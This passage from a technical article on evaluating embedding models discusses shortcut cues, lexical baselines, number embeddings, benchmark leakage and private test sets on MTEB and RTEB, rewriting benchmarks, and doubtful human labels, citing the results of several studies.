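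The early measurements were poor predictors of final performance on Basque speech and speaker verification, where the finished encoders all performed about equally well. Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*, also found that rank could track the progress of training but couldn't reliably identify the best layer for a task. Labels were still the better guide where they were available. In Whetten and colleagues' experiment, a quick labelled test at the same early stage had a correlation of 0.95 with the final error rate.

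## Can surface cues produce a high score?

Labelled tasks can mislead too, because an embedding can score well by capturing shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer on the test data but isn't what the test was meant to measure. Many shortcuts are surface cues, such as shared words, the brightness of a photograph or the language of a document.

### How a shortcut passes a test

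Suppose someone wants to know whether an image encoder captures which animals are active at night. They collect 100 photographs of night animals, of which 90 are dark, and 100 photographs of other animals, of which 10 are dark. A probe that relies only on brightness will be right 90% of the time. Testing it on held-out photographs from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because brightness and nighttime activity are correlated there too. In a new collection where every photograph is equally bright, the same probe would do no better than guessing.

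*Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* points out that learning a shortcut differs from overfitting because a shortcut raises the score on both training and test data. The predictors were supposed to identify the mutations that matter in cancer, but they had learned to recognize genes linked to cancer.

Researchers call scoring well from surface cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to tiny signals from its handler. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* describes a case from natural language inference, where a system has to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). A system that sees only the hypothesis does significantly better than one that always guesses the most common label, so the wording of the hypothesis must contain clues to some of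 the answers.

The probe checks described earlier don't solve the problem of surface cues. A control task with random labels measures how much a probe can memorize, but a shortcut is a real pattern in the data, so a probe can use it without memorizing. Comparison with an untrained encoder can help, but not when training has made the cue easier to read, which sometimes happens.

Researchers can measure how well a surface cue alone performs on the task, for example with a lexical baseline. They can also build a test in which the cue points to the wrong answer.

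### Paraphrases against shared words

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, built tests of this second kind from groups of three texts. Here is one of them:

- Anchor: "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes"
- Paraphrase: "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes"
- Distractor: "People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes"

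The distractor shares eight of the anchor's nine words, but the paraphrase shares only six. As in the earlier odd-one-out tests, an embedding passes if the anchor and paraphrase are the closest pair.

The researchers tested pre-trained and instruction-tuned language models from the Llama and Gemma families, and two models trained to produce embeddings. They used 4,752 items from SugarCrepe++, a collection of image captions, and 125,000 triplets from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements.

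The two embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the distractors are about a different person or thing. For the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The paraphrase shares three words with the anchor and the distractor shares only two, so counting shared words would give the right answer in this example.

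SugarCrepe++ was much harder. The embedding models did best when the distractor changed the main object in the scene, and struggled when it changed only an attribute (e.g. open or closed) or a relation (e.g. a motorcycle inside or outside a building).

Rizwan and colleagues treat these failures as evidence that shared words outweigh meaning. That is fair if two sentences have the same meaning only when they are true of exactly the same scenes. But two pictures of people beside pizza boxes are very similar even if the boxes are open in only one, and someone searching for pictures of a pizza party might be happy with either. The test is most relevant to uses where one changed detail makes a result wrong, such as checking whether two reports agree.

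The researchers also ran the triplets on every layer of the language models. Triplet failures peaked around the middle layers, even though a linear probe for word identity did worst there and shared words might therefore be expected to matter least. Scores on MTEB's classification and retrieval tasks also dipped at that depth. So if individual words are harder to identify in a layer, that layer doesn't necessarily represent meaning instead.

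Another experiment tested BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality that matches the embeddings of individual words in two texts. For each of 500 documents, a language model wrote a distractor that reused the document's words but was about something else. The distractor scored at least as high as the real summary 64% of the time. The distractors were deliberately extreme, because the model was told to try to use every word in the document, so the result is weak evidence about how BERTScore handles ordinary bad summaries. But it shows that shared wording can produce a high embedding-based score even when the meaning is completely wrong.

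### Two kilometres and 2,000 metres

In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 text encoders on lengths, masses, volumes and times. They used measurements because people can disagree about how similar two captions are, but not about whether 2 kilometres equals 2,000 metres.

For each measurement, such as "5 meters", they ranked other measurements in the same unit by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They then compared this ranking with the true order of closeness using Kendall's correlation, multiplied by 100, so that 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The best encoder, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scored 50.3, and the average was 35.8. Given two measurements, the best encoder ranked the closer one first about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models didn't clearly do better, as the versions of Qwen3-Embedding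 with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights scored 38.4, 39.5 and 37.2.

Some of the mistakes suggest that the encoders were comparing digits. For both of the encoders that the paper examines most closely, 2.5 metres was more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. To test this explanation, Opitz and Michail took 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. They compared the similarity of the embeddings with closeness in value and with similarity of spelling, measured by how many single-character edits turn one number into the other. These are the correlations for four of the encoders:

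| Encoder | Closeness in value | Similarity of spelling |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | 3.3 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 18.3 | 36.7 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 26.9 | 39.7 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 28.1 | 21.0 |

The researchers also measured spelling using the pieces into which each encoder splits a number. For 19 of the 24 encoders, at least one of the two spelling measures correlated more strongly than closeness in value did.

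There is good evidence that spelling has a large influence on how encoders embed numbers, but not all encoders ignore magnitude. Between pairs of whole numbers, spelling was the better predictor for all 24 encoders. Between pairs of decimals, closeness in value was the better predictor for nine of them, including multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which scored 49.1 for value and 28.1 for spelling. The two are hard to separate completely, because numbers such as 412 and 415 are close in both spelling and value.

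The embeddings might contain the right information in a form that cosine similarity misses. Opitz and Michail tested this by training a linear probe on the absolute difference between two embeddings at each coordinate. On held-out measurements, the average correlation rose only from 33.4 to 36.4, and no encoder exceeded 52, so poor weighting of the coordinates probably doesn't explain the low correlations. A probe that estimated the quantity from each embedding and then compared the two estimates might still do better.

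### Implied meaning

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that text encoders capture what a sentence states but mostly miss what it implies. "Bart managed to pass the test" suggests that nobody expected him to, and "Sam quit smoking" presupposes that Sam used to smoke. They tested 14 encoders on seven datasets covering implications like these, speakers' attitudes, and social or political meaning.

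They included a lexical baseline that represents each text only by the words and parts of words in it. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. Different encoders were best on different datasets, but the last row gives the average of a single encoder, GTE-Qwen, which had the highest overall:

| What the dataset tests | Random guessing | Lexical baseline | Sentence-BERT | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
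| Implied statements | 48.5 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 80.3 |
| Assumptions taken for granted | 54.1 | 75.3 | 72.8 | 87.7 |
| What an expression refers to | 38.8 | 48.2 | 55.7 | 70.4 |
| Stance towards a politician | 51.3 | 73.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 |
| Implicit hate speech | 27.5 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 67.1 |
| Social bias | 59.2 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 85.4 |
| Political leaning of news | 34.5 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 71.5 |
| **Average** | **44.8** | **62.2** | **64.8** | **75.2** |

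Sun and colleagues conclude that even the best current encoders make only "marginal" gains over the lexical baseline. The gain is marginal for Sentence-BERT, which scores only 2.6 points above the baseline on average and below it on two datasets. But the version they tested is small, with 23 million weights. GTE-Qwen, which has 7.6 billion, scores 13 points above the baseline. By the relative measure used in VecEval, Sentence-BERT makes 7% fewer errors than the baseline and GTE-Qwen makes 34% fewer.

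The gains also vary widely around the average. The best encoder gained 30 points on political leaning and 24 on implied statements, but fewer than 5 on social bias. "Marginal" fairly describes the gains on social bias, and perhaps on hate speech, but not the results as a whole.

The baseline scored 17 points above random guessing on datasets that are supposed to go beyond surface meaning. On social bias, the baseline scored 80.7% using only a list of words, so an encoder's score of 85.4% does not by itself show that it understands prejudice. On one task about drawing inferences from implied statements, the baseline scored 86.0%, higher than nine of the 14 encoders.

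A lexical baseline can also be misleadingly weak. On a sarcasm task where random guessing scored 51.0%, the baseline scored 12.5%. A system with no useful information should score near chance, so this result suggests that words associated with one answer in the training items were associated with the other in the test items. Sentence-BERT scored 34.0%, a gain of more than 20 points over the baseline but still well below chance.

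Sun and colleagues accept that the encoders don't fail completely, and suggest that they do better when the implied meaning tends to go with particular words or phrases. This may be right, since an encoder could, for example, recognize a newspaper's political leaning from its house style. But the same explanation could account for a high score on any of these datasets. Testing it requires texts with similar wording but different implications, which the researchers recommend including in future training data.

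They also concede that surface meaning may be enough for many kinds of search, recommendation and clustering, and that full language models may be better suited to implied meaning. They reply that an embedding often determines which documents a language model reads. If a search for criticism of a policy returns only articles that praise it, the language model can't recover the missing critical articles.

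### Text on X-rays and people holding fish

Image embeddings have their own surface cues. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) traced the similarity between two image embeddings to the parts of the images responsible for it. A version of the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an announcement by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD.

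The method, called BiLRP, starts from the dot product of the two embeddings. For the bat and the owl in the toy set, this is 0.9 × 0.8 for flight plus 0.9 × 0.85 for night activity, so each coordinate contributes about half of the similarity. The coordinates of a real encoder have no such labels, so BiLRP divides each term among pairs of units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each pair contributed, and repeats this down to the input. Each pair of patches, one from each image, then has a score for how much it added to the similarity.

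The researchers applied this to a classifier for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. To imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, they combined 2,597 negative scans from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 scans from a collection on GitHub, 342 of them positive. They fed the scans to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, and trained the classifier on its embeddings.

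The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative scans equal weight, was 88.6% on test scans from patients who weren't in the training set. It classified every NIH scan correctly but misclassified 40% of the negative GitHub scans as COVID-19. All the positive scans came from GitHub, so a classifier could score well partly by recognizing the source.

BiLRP suggested that the similarity in the pairs of positive scans the paper shows came largely from text printed on both images, not from the lungs. This probably explains at least some of the false alarms, since GitHub's negative scans could have similar text. But the 40% rate comes from ten mistakes on only 25 negative GitHub scans, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. The researchers also didn't report how removing the text affected the error rate.

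One study tested the effect of a cue directly on ordinary photographs by training linear classifiers to distinguish eight types of truck and 16 types of fish. The classifiers used embeddings from CLIP and from two encoders trained only on images, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. BiLRP showed that CLIP's embeddings of two garbage trucks were similar partly because both pictures had a logo in the corner. For fish, all three encoders responded mainly to the people in the pictures.

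The researchers then put the logo on every truck picture, so that it no longer helped to tell the classes apart. For fish, they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy as a percentage and includes a network trained on labelled images:

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
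| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

CLIP had the best score on the original truck pictures, but the network trained with labels did better once every picture had the logo. This is strong evidence that the logo mattered, because the researchers changed nothing else in the pictures. When they removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%.

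The fish results are harder to interpret because pictures with people may be more difficult. The network trained with labels lost 2.0 points on them and Barlow Twins lost 7.5, so Barlow Twins' reliance on people may explain roughly 5 points of its loss. In both experiments, most of the accuracy remained after the cue stopped helping, so the shortcut accounted for only part of each score.

Kauffmann and colleagues trace these cues to the training objectives. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text in an image often helps. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognize two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the picture is enough to match them. Training can therefore strengthen a surface cue. The problem can also spread to the many other models that use CLIP's embeddings. PubMedCLIP seems to have inherited its attention to text this way.

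A cue can be hard for people to see. PatchCore finds defective products by comparing embeddings of small image patches with those from normal products. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when researchers changed the software that shrinks the photographs. The new software produced better images but removed fine pixel-level noise that PatchCore had partly relied on. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists similar cases in other fields, including medical models that pick up on the hospital or the scanner.

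### When language or source organizes the space

A surface cue can raise the score on one task and lower it on another. Suppose the first coordinate of a document embedding tracks the subject and the second tracks the language. A German ruling on tax is at (1, 0), its French translation is at (1, 1), and a German ruling on divorce is at (1.4, 0). The tax ruling is closer to the divorce ruling (distance 0.4) than to its translation (distance 1), so the embedding fails a test of finding the translation, but a test with only German documents would not reveal this problem.

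Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, found this pattern in real embeddings. They call language and source "confounders", attributes that distort comparisons between documents. One of their collections has summaries of 2,784 Swiss court decisions, each in German, French and Italian. With embeddings from a small multilingual encoder, a linear probe identified the language almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. When the researchers used a summary in one language to search for the same summary in another, the match was among the first ten results only 49.2% of the time.

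They then removed the language information with a method called LEACE. According to *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), which had used it on document embeddings before, LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible while making sure that no linear classifier can use them to predict the chosen attribute better than a trivial guess. In the small example, it would amount to deleting the language coordinate. The guarantee covers only the documents used to fit the method, but the effect carried over to new ones. These are the shares of searches that found the matching document in the first ten results:

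| Collection | Attribute removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court decisions | Language | 49.2% | 96.9% |
| Swiss laws | Language | 78.4% | 98.1% |
| News reports of the same events | Language | 59.7% | 87.7% |
| Summaries of US Supreme Court cases | Source | 62.6% | 80.0% |

The embeddings already contained the information needed to match most of these documents, but language or source had dominated the distances between them. A low retrieval score can therefore understate what an embedding captures, just as a shortcut can make a score too high.

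Kiepura and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language or source information can be removed from embeddings when nobody has recorded it. One of their methods clusters the embeddings with k-means and removes whatever separates the clusters. On the Swiss court decisions, it did exactly as well as the method that used the real language labels. The clusters evidently matched the languages (German, French and Italian), so someone using k-means to find legal topics would have found the languages instead.

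Using clusters to remove an unwanted attribute works poorly when that attribute doesn't dominate the embedding space. With a different encoder, MiniLM, the clusters of Supreme Court summaries barely matched their sources. Removing the cluster information raised the retrieval score only from 69.7% to 71.5%, while using the real source labels raised it to 74.9%.

Even LEACE with the real labels didn't remove all traces of language. On the Swiss court decisions, it reduced the linear probe's AUROC to 0.577, close to chance (0.5), but a small neural network still reached 0.923. Retrieval improved anyway, because it depends only on distances. Hiding an attribute, such as the author's identity, would require a stronger method.

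Removing more directions can also damage the embedding. When the researchers tested their broader edits on five unrelated legal search tasks, nDCG fell by 0.007 to 0.020. *The Medium Is Not the Message* adds that removing one known attribute leaves unknown ones in place, and that it is unclear how this affects the bias they cause.

### When a surface cue is part of the meaning

Whether language is a nuisance depends on the user. A lawyer who wants every version of a ruling doesn't care what language each is in, but someone who reads only Italian does. Likewise, Opitz and Michail point out that similar spelling can be useful for product codes, version numbers and dates. A search for one version of a program should probably return the neighbouring versions, which will have similar names.

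Wording can also carry meaning, so an encoder that ignores it completely can't capture everything the wording conveys. Sun and colleagues give the example of "workin'" for "working", which can signal informality or membership of a group. A paraphrase test treats that difference as irrelevant, so an embedding that captured it might lose points.

Offensive words are a harder case because they are real evidence of hate speech. But a classifier that relies only on them will miss hostility in polite language and may flag someone who quotes an insult to condemn it.

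A useful test is whether the cue would still predict the right answer wherever people plan to use the embedding. Text printed on an X-ray fails because another hospital will label its scans differently. The word "police" painted on a van passes because it is part of what makes the vehicle a police van. An encoder that reads the word has captured something true about the picture, even though it uses the same ability that led CLIP to rely on a logo.

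## Do high scores survive new wording, unseen data and doubtful labels?

A benchmark score measures how well an encoder did on particular texts with particular labels. The encoder may do worse on texts from another source, or on the same texts reworded. If people can't agree on the right labels, a high score may be weaker evidence than it seems.

### Training close to the test

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 hotel reviews from one website, labelled by topic, and its creators set 2,000 of them aside for testing. If a developer trains an encoder on some of those 2,000, test items have leaked, and the encoder can score well by memorizing them. Training only on the other 8,000 avoids this leak, but those reviews still come from the same website and the same sort of guests as the test reviews. The same people also labelled them, so the encoder can learn where those labellers drew the line between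 "service" and "cleanliness". Its score is therefore good evidence about reviews from that website but weaker evidence about anything else.

In a classification task, the readout trains on those 8,000 reviews anyway. Training the encoder on them too is a problem, because a frozen encoder's score is supposed to show how useful its vectors are for tasks it wasn't trained on.

Both problems have affected MTEB, the large collection of text tasks. In 2025, AlexeyVatolin (2025), a contributor, prepared new versions of some classification datasets to fix problems such as duplicates and test items that were also in the training set. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, deal with the subtler problem of encoders that train on a benchmark's own training sets. They give each encoder a "zero-shot score":

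z = 1 − n_train/n_total

Here n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is the number the encoder trained on. The encoder e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a zero-shot score of 95% on the second English version of MTEB, which means it trained on about two of the benchmark's 41 tasks. On the older English version, Chung and colleagues found that the highest-ranked encoders got their scores by training on the benchmark's tasks.

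The maintainers first used the score to filter the leaderboard, showing only encoders that scored 100% and those whose training data was unknown. The filter removed encoders whose developers admitted to using one of the datasets but kept those whose developers disclosed nothing. Users objected that this punished honesty, and the maintainers replaced the filter with a more gradual one. One MTEB contributor suggested that companies could certify that they hadn't trained on the benchmark without revealing what they had trained on.

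Even with full disclosure, the zero-shot score is coarse. A dataset of a thousand examples affects it as much as one of a million. It also leaves out training data that resembles the test, such as hotel reviews from another website.

### Private test data

RTEB, a 2025 retrieval benchmark, keeps some of its data secret. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025), it launched with 20 public datasets and 13 private ones, mostly about law, finance, health care and code. MTEB's maintainers run the private tests and publish only a description, some statistics and a few samples of each private dataset. If an encoder does much worse on the private datasets than on the public ones, it has probably overfitted to the public ones. As stephantul points out in *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, keeping data private also prevents developers with a lot of computing power from climbing the leaderboard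 by trial and error, but it makes the leaderboard laborious to update.

Octen, a developer of embedding models, has published both averages for 18 encoders. These are seven of them, with nDCG for the top ten results multiplied by 100:

| Encoder | Public | Private | Public rank | Private rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 79.5 | 81.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Octen-Embedding-4B | 77.5 | 79.4 | 2 | 6 |
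| voyage-3-large | 74.3 | 82.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.1 | 78.4 | 5 | 8 |
| voyage-3.5 | 71.4 | 81.0 | 7 | 3 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 12 | 17 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 50.9 | 70.9 | 18 | 12 |

Hugging Face reported at the launch that some encoders did notably worse on the private datasets than on the public ones. In Octen's table, all 18 encoders did better on the private datasets, by about 10 points on average. The private datasets seem to be easier, so an overfitted encoder can still score higher on them. To detect overfitting, it is more useful to compare an encoder's scores with those of other encoders.

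Octen built its encoders on the Qwen3 family, so Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a natural baseline. Octen's 8B encoder is 6.4 points ahead of it on the public datasets and 3.2 points ahead on the private ones. The private gain could be smaller partly because the private datasets are easier, which leaves less room to improve. But it is also smaller as a share of the distance to a perfect score, at 15% compared with 24% on the public datasets. So Octen's training seems to have produced a real improvement that the public score exaggerates. That training included millions of synthetic query-document pairs, made to cover the same four fields and 20 languages as RTEB. These pairs wouldn't lower an encoder's zero-shot score, because they aren't one of the benchmark's datasets.

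Changes in rank can have other causes, such as the languages of the datasets. Hugging Face lists seven of the 13 private datasets as German, French or Japanese, while only four of the 20 public ones include languages other than English. This might explain why NV-Embed-v2, built mainly for English, fell from 12th to 17th.

Private datasets also aren't always unseen. One of RTEB's comes from TAT-QA, a published set of questions about financial reports, and others use French court decisions and Japanese laws that anyone can download. The maintainers can hide how they turned this material into a test, but an encoder's training data may already include it.

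The bigger problem was who could see the private datasets. Octen complained that some competitors could, and argued that certain models' advantages were concentrated there. Octen had a stake in this, since it led on the public datasets but not on the private ones. The RTEB announcement has an author whose Hugging Face profile lists both the benchmark's organization and Voyage AI, which makes the voyage encoders. This isn't evidence that Voyage trained on the private data, and the maintainers had promised not to publish models trained on it, though outsiders can't check whether they kept that promise.

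MTEB has since removed the column of private scores from its *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard and changed its code to base the ranking on public tasks alone. A note on the leaderboard says the removal is temporary. Octen's table is therefore a snapshot from before the change, and the leaderboard no longer shows how far public and private scores differ for newer encoders.

### The same texts in new words

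Rewriting the public data is another way to make a test unfamiliar. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the inputs of existing MTEB tasks during evaluation. For example, "My parcel never arrived" might become "I still haven't received my package", and the correct label should stay the same. The process is repeated three times with different random choices, so developers can't prepare for one fixed set of rewritten texts.

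They tested 16 encoders on 32 datasets in 42 languages. Eleven of the encoders took the 19 English tests and nine took the 13 multilingual ones, with four taking both. There were eight kinds of rewriting, in three groups. The last column shows roughly how often two encoders kept their order on an English dataset after the rewriting, which I calculated from the paper's rank correlations:

| What changes | Kinds of rewriting | Pairs in the same order |
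|---|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase; translate and translate back; switch between formal and informal | 87% |
| Length | Expand; summarize; expand and then summarize | 81% |
| Language | Translate all texts into one random language; translate each into its own random language | 69% |

English scores fell by 8.4 points on average. Much of this drop came from giving translated texts to encoders built for English, which hardly matters to someone who searches only English documents. Without the language changes, the average drop was 4.6 points. For the four encoders run on both sets of tests, all multilingual, the average drop was 5.0 points with the language changes and 4.4 without them.

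NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth in the English ranking, and F2LLM-v2-4B moved up from second to first. Frank and Afli compared 14 versions of three model families and found that the difference between scores on the original and rewritten texts stayed at around five points for most sizes. Larger versions scored higher on both kinds of text, by similar amounts. Their robustness improved most clearly on translated texts.

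Known training on the benchmark doesn't explain why the encoders scored lower on the new wording. When Frank and Afli kept only the combinations in which, according to MTEB's records, the encoder hadn't trained on the dataset, English scores still fell by 8.8 points on average. However, those records depend on what developers disclose.

Scores on the multilingual datasets fell by only about two points. The reason isn't clear, because those datasets also have different texts and tasks. When the researchers translated one English similarity test into German, rewriting still lowered scores less on the German version (10.2 points) than on the English original (14.9 points).

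### Did the rewriting preserve the answers?

A lower score on rewritten text shows a fault in the encoder only if the rewriting leaves the correct answer unchanged. To check this, three people rated 100 English examples of each of the eight kinds of rewriting from 1 to 5 for quality (how well the rewriting made the intended change while keeping the meaning) and for fluency. The averages were 4.1 for quality and 4.4 for fluency, and every kind of rewriting passed the researchers' threshold of 3. A smaller check with Spanish texts gave similar results.

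For most kinds of rewriting, the quality ratings correlated only weakly (about −0.2) with how far each text's embedding had moved, so embeddings often moved a lot even when people considered the new version faithful. Bad rewriting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drops.

But a faithful rewriting of each text can still change the label of a pair. If "a man is slicing bread" becomes "someone is preparing food", and its partner becomes "a person is cooking", the two sentences may be more alike than before. Frank and Afli tested this on one dataset of rated sentence pairs, with one kind of rewriting from each group:

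| Rewriting | Average change in people's rating (0–5 scale) | Ratings within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.65 | 88% |
| Expand, then summarize | 0.41 | 96% |
| Translate | 0.45 | 90% |

Some of this is probably ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always rate the same pair the same way twice. But if the right answers did change this much, even a perfect encoder would lose some points against the old ratings. I would treat the 4.6-point drop as an upper estimate of how much the encoders' own sensitivity to wording and length lowers their scores on these tests. The check also covered only similarity ratings. In a retrieval task, a summary could leave out the one detail that made a document the right answer.

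### Robustness and clustering

Frank and Afli tested whether scores survive changes that keep the meaning. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, also tested whether similarity falls when the meaning changes. They took long documents and made three kinds of superficial change, such as adding typos, and three that altered the meaning, such as negating a statement. An encoder passed an item if the original was closest to the superficially changed version, next closest to a summary, and furthest from the version with the altered meaning. These are the results for five commercial encoders, with clustering measured by V-measure on 11 MTEB datasets:

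| Encoder | Clustering | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.483 | 0.011 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.443 | 0.243 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.397 | 0.229 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.396 | 0.070 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.387 | 0.319 |

Of the five encoders, the best at clustering passed only 1.1% of the robustness items, and the worst at clustering passed the most. Goel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but only those two encoders show it. The other three rank the same on both measures; the second best at clustering, for example, was also the second most robust.

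This test may still conflict with grouping documents by subject. If someone negates one sentence in a long article about a tax law, the article is still about that law. An encoder that groups documents by subject should keep the two versions close together, probably closer than the original is to a short summary, and the test counts that as a failure. The highest robustness score, 0.333, went to a method that only counts the character edits between two texts. So the small encoder's score of 0.011 shows that it is unsuitable for noticing changed facts, but it doesn't measure how well the encoder handles meaning in general.

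### When people disagree with the labels

Rewriting leaves the original labels in place, and some of those were doubtful from the start. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, had people do small versions of 16 MTEB datasets, some in several languages, and scored them in the same way as 13 encoders. People averaged 77.6% and the best encoder 80.1%, which put people fourth. The results varied greatly between tasks. This table gives the best encoder's score separately for each one:

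| Task | People | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic sentiment | 95.0 | 77.5 |
| Russian sentiment | 92.5 | 81.2 |
| Arabic sentence similarity | 67.5 | 40.9 |
| English sentence similarity | 83.1 | 88.5 |
| English reranking | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| Clustering arXiv papers | 49.2 | 84.6 |

The encoders' largest lead is on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. El Assadi and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of papers two annotators both put together or both kept apart. It equals 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. On the arXiv papers it was −0.001, so the annotators agreed no more than chance would predict.

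The labels came from arXiv's subject categories. One of the papers, about learning from sound and video together, could reasonably go under computer vision, machine learning or audio processing, but arXiv's label puts it under only one. An encoder trained on many scientific papers can learn which category such work usually gets, and k-means will then reproduce arXiv's grouping. Beating people by 35 points on this task may therefore mean that the encoder has learned how arXiv categorizes papers rather than that it understands them better.

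arXiv's categories could still be meaningful despite this. If one person sorted the Clevr-4 images by colour and another by shape, their agreement would also be at chance level, although both had sorted perfectly. The annotators may likewise have followed sensible but different principles, such as grouping by method or by application. They could also make as many groups as they liked, while evaluators normally set the number of groups for k-means. The encoder's high score is useful to someone who wants to file papers the way arXiv does, but it is poor evidence that the encoder captures a paper's subject better than one that groups by method.

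Emotion labels have a similar problem. People matched the dataset's label for only 45.8% of short messages. Their agreement with each other had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For example, the dataset allows only one emotion for the message "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous".

El Assadi and colleagues consider reranking a more reliable test because people agreed fairly well on which documents answered a query. Twelve of the 13 encoders, including the smallest, beat people on English reranking, but I'm less sure that this lead means much. The annotators could only mark each document as relevant or not, while an encoder gives every document its own score. If a person marks the one right document and also a wrong one, the two are tied, and the average precision is 1 or 0.5 depending on how the tie is broken. An encoder that gives both documents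 high scores, but the right one a slightly higher score, gets 1.

The human figures are also rough. Each task had between 20 and 50 items, and with 40 items, a score of 95% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 83% to 99%. Two people annotated each English task, and one annotated each task in another language. All the annotators were male co-authors of the paper, aged 20 to 35, who worked in language processing. Specialists might have agreed more about arXiv papers, and a broader group might have agreed less about emotions. The human lead over encoders in Arabic sentiment is too large for the small sample to explain, but it depends on a single annotator.

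The paper recommends publishing human agreement next to every model score, and fixing or removing tasks where agreement is very low. Publishing agreement seems clearly right, but removing tasks is more questionable because, as the paper acknowledges, people sometimes disagree for good reasons. A benchmark without any low-agreement tasks would favour distinctions everyone already agrees on.

### Language models as a reference

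Reference scores are cheaper to get from language models than from people. In HUME, nine language models did the same tasks as people, except clustering. The best averaged 76.1%, compared with 81.2% for people. The largest gap was in reranking, where people scored 88.3% and the best language model 78.0%.

El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, made a larger comparison with newer models, testing ten language models and 26 encoders on 37 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model, averaged 77.6, and Octen-8B, the best encoder, averaged 77.2. The difference is well within the margin of error. (Gemini's average happens to equal the human one in HUME, but the tasks were different.)

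| Type of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Octen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 85.2 | 90.1 |
| Clustering | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| Sentence similarity | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Judging pairs of texts | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| Retrieval | 64.5 | 56.0 |

Running the benchmark once cost $154 with Gemini and 11 cents with Octen, so the encoder is much better value for most of these tasks.

The tie doesn't mean that the two understand text equally well, because they had different information to work with. In classification, the encoders' readout used the full set of labelled training examples, while the language models had only the label names and a description of the task. Labelled examples show where the labellers drew the boundaries between categories, which matters a great deal when a dataset sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. El Assadi and colleagues add that the leading encoders had trained on data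 that overlaps with these subjects and labels. Part of their lead in classification therefore comes from having trained on data similar to the test data.

In retrieval, the language models could read the query together with the entire collection, but only because the collections had at most 415 documents. As with LIMIT, Gemini's 8.5-point lead suggests that the documents contain relevant information that the encoders' rankings don't reflect.

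With larger collections, a language model can instead reorder a shortlist that an encoder has found. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries require reasoning, this raised nDCG from 22.3 to 35.1. On BEIR, the more familiar set of retrieval tests, the strongest encoder scored 63.1 alone, while the best combination with a second model scored 60.3. This may be because the encoder's training data was much closer to BEIR than to BRIGHT.

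## Can embeddings with similar scores differ in what they represent?

Two encoders can get the same score on a test and still represent the inputs differently, because the score depends only on the distinctions the task requires. This is true even if the test has no leaked items, surface cues don't help, and everyone agrees on the labels.

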